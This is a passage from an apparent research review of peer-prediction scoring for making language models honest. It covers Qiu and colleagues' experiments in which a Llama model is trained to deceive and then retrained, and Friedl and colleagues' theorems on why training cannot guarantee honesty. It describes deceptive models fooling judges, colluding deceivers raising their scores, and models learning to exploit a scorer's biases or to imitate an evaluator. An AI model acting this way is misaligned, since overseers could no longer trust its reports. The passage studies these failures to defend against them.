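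Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. No other equilibrium gives participants more on average, though they can get as much if they all flip their answers. The theorem states that honesty also gives experts their highest equilibrium payoff, but the proof covers only participants. The method can reward experts for accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule. An expert would then score higher if everyone always gave the same answer, because it could predict every answer with certainty.

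Models trained on different data will not start with the same beliefs. A second theorem therefore lets beliefs differ, provided that every agent's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, no agent can expect to gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by lying. Both numbers must be at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

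Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ limits how far agents' beliefs differ, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The theorem requires many participants and experts. If $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 5%, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,500 of each. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, the requirement rises to about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so their results have to be judged without relying on this theorem.

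### Training a model with a much smaller expert

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then tried to reverse this without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on subjects from mathematics to law. An expert model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of each participant, scored the answers. The researchers formed 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each.

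This restored most of the model's lost accuracy. It worked better than the usual alternative, in which a judge model grades each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also compared how well the two methods tell honest answers from deceptive ones. In each test, the honest and deceptive participants were copies of the same model with different instructions. When the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades did worse than random guessing because convincing falsehoods fooled the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

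Qiu and colleagues use the analogy of a trial to explain why the gap between honest and dishonest participants' scores widens as the expert becomes weaker relative to them. A capable juror, like a strong expert, can work out most of the case alone, so testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on testimony, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a dishonest one does more harm.

The pattern has exceptions. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter expert on 74%.

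### What the training experiment leaves out

Using four copies of one model makes the problem easier. The three honest copies tend to have the same knowledge and phrase answers alike, so the score can restore honesty by favoring whatever is typical of the majority. Copies are also likely to share mistakes, which the score cannot penalize. All the copies received the same question, so none had observed anything the others hadn't, and the deceptive copy lied because it was instructed to, not to bring about a particular outcome.

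Qiu and colleagues addressed the concern about similarity in further evaluations, using participants from three model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts again did well against larger participants. The result was the same with a model whose misleading answers came from ordinary training on human feedback instead of from a prompt. These tests covered only scoring, not training.

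A score can separate honest models from deceptive ones without being higher for correct answers. Another test measured the correlation between scores and correctness, using participating models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
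| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a simple right-or-wrong result are always low. This explains why the figures are small but not why two are negative. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so training on those scores could have made the participants less accurate. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

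The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers and using the one that does best, which is how they chose their own. To do this, a principal needs some correct answers at the start, much as Han and colleagues' adaptive payments need an initial period with true labels.

The method also assumes that the expert is honest. Paying experts for accurate probabilities is meant to ensure this, but the experiments didn't use those payments. Qiu and colleagues considered them unnecessary because weak models tend not to be deceptive. That may be reasonable for a model with 0.135 billion parameters that nobody has tried to corrupt. It would be less reasonable if the participants' owner could influence which expert the principal used.

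### When deceivers are in the majority

The incentive theorems cover the case where one agent lies and the others are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones, so a higher score became evidence of dishonesty.

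With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have scored if it alone had changed its behavior. On average, honesty led to a higher score in every mix, so a participant in a deceptive majority could still gain by becoming honest.

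These results are encouraging for very small experts, but they are a mild test of collusion. The deceivers all received the same instruction to write convincing falsehoods, but they didn't agree on which falsehood to tell or learn from their scores. Agents that could coordinate might all give the same false answer or include the same unusual phrases. Because the expert has to predict the target's whole text, shared wording could raise the score even if it were irrelevant to the question. Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs further research.

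### Whether honesty outlasts the payments

Mechanism design takes an agent's aims as given and arranges rewards so that honesty serves them. Training changes the aims, and the model must then behave well when nobody is scoring it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this makes training for honesty a different problem from mechanism design. In an auction, the seller hands over the item, so bidders have a reason to bid honestly at that moment. A language model in everyday use gains nothing from an honest answer unless training has made honesty or a high score one of its aims.

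One example is a model that learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, a model that reports what it believes about the code will give the same answers and earn the same rewards as one that predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the first model reports the bug and the second calls the code correct.

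Friedl and colleagues turn this into two theorems about a training process that rewards a model for matching an evaluator's best guess:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally is dishonest, because it earns more by repeating the evaluator's mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or one that imitates the evaluator. This holds if the training process has no preference among models that perform optimally in training.

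The proof of the second theorem constructs two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will accept", that produce the same behavior throughout training. A process that uses only that behavior therefore cannot distinguish them.

The setting makes the designer's task easier in some respects. The model and the designer describe the world with the same variables, questions are unambiguous, and the model is never mistaken about what it directly observes. An honest answer is the value the model considers most likely. The first theorem also requires that the model's answer affect nothing in the environment except its own reward, which would exclude the relay game, where a report changes what another agent does.

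The first theorem doesn't apply directly to peer-scored training, because a peer score doesn't reward matching. Under Qiu and colleagues' assumptions, a participant that knows better than its peers still scores highest by reporting honestly, because the expert correctly infers what an honest answer implies about the peers' answers. This depends on the expert's probabilities being right. If a real expert favors some kinds of false answer, as the larger experts seem to have done, a capable participant can learn which kinds and exploit them. Training then rewards dishonesty for much the same reason as in the theorem.

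Friedl and colleagues also prove a general version of the second theorem, which covers any training objective that another goal can match in training but not elsewhere. For example, even if honesty earned the highest peer score on every training question, a model could have learned "say whatever scores best with these peers" instead of "report what I observed". The two goals might lead to different reports if all the peers shared a mistake, or if the model had a stake in the outcome and knew that nobody would score its report.

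The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training of this kind cannot guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. It doesn't cover training that favors honest models for some other reason, for example because it uses evidence about a model's internal activations. It also doesn't rule out a mechanism that keeps scoring reports after training. With such a mechanism, the model doesn't have to value honesty for its own sake, but it must keep pursuing the score, and the score must still favor honesty in the situations where the principal uses it.

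### The missing experiment

These experiments each include part of the problem that a principal faces when it has only agents' reports.

| Study | Did the agent observe something its audience could not? | Did it gain by lying? | Did its reward depend on peers' reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No stated gain | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | In some tasks, according to the prompt | No |
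| Bottman and Oblomkov | No | Yes | No, on a checker |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

The peer elicitation games described earlier belong with the last row. None of these studies tests whether peer scores keep agents honest about private observations when the agents have a stake in what the principal does next.

The relay game could be adapted to do this. Suppose two relays see the same map, and the principal awards each of them $k$ points per cell under the correlated agreement mechanism. If the four possible values are equally common and the other relay is honest, a relay that reports one false value loses $k$ points on average. In the round shown earlier, the relay could have gained one point by falsely reporting the 2 as a 0. In theory, setting $k$ above 1 would therefore stop that lie.

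An experiment could vary $k$, compare relays with and without a private score, and see whether misreporting decreases where the theory predicts. It could let the relays talk to each other, because two relays that report the same false value still match on that cell. It could also give each relay a slightly different view of the map, so that honest reports sometimes disagree. To test Friedl and colleagues' concern, researchers would train relays on these payments, stop the payments but keep the private score, and measure how many reports were still true.
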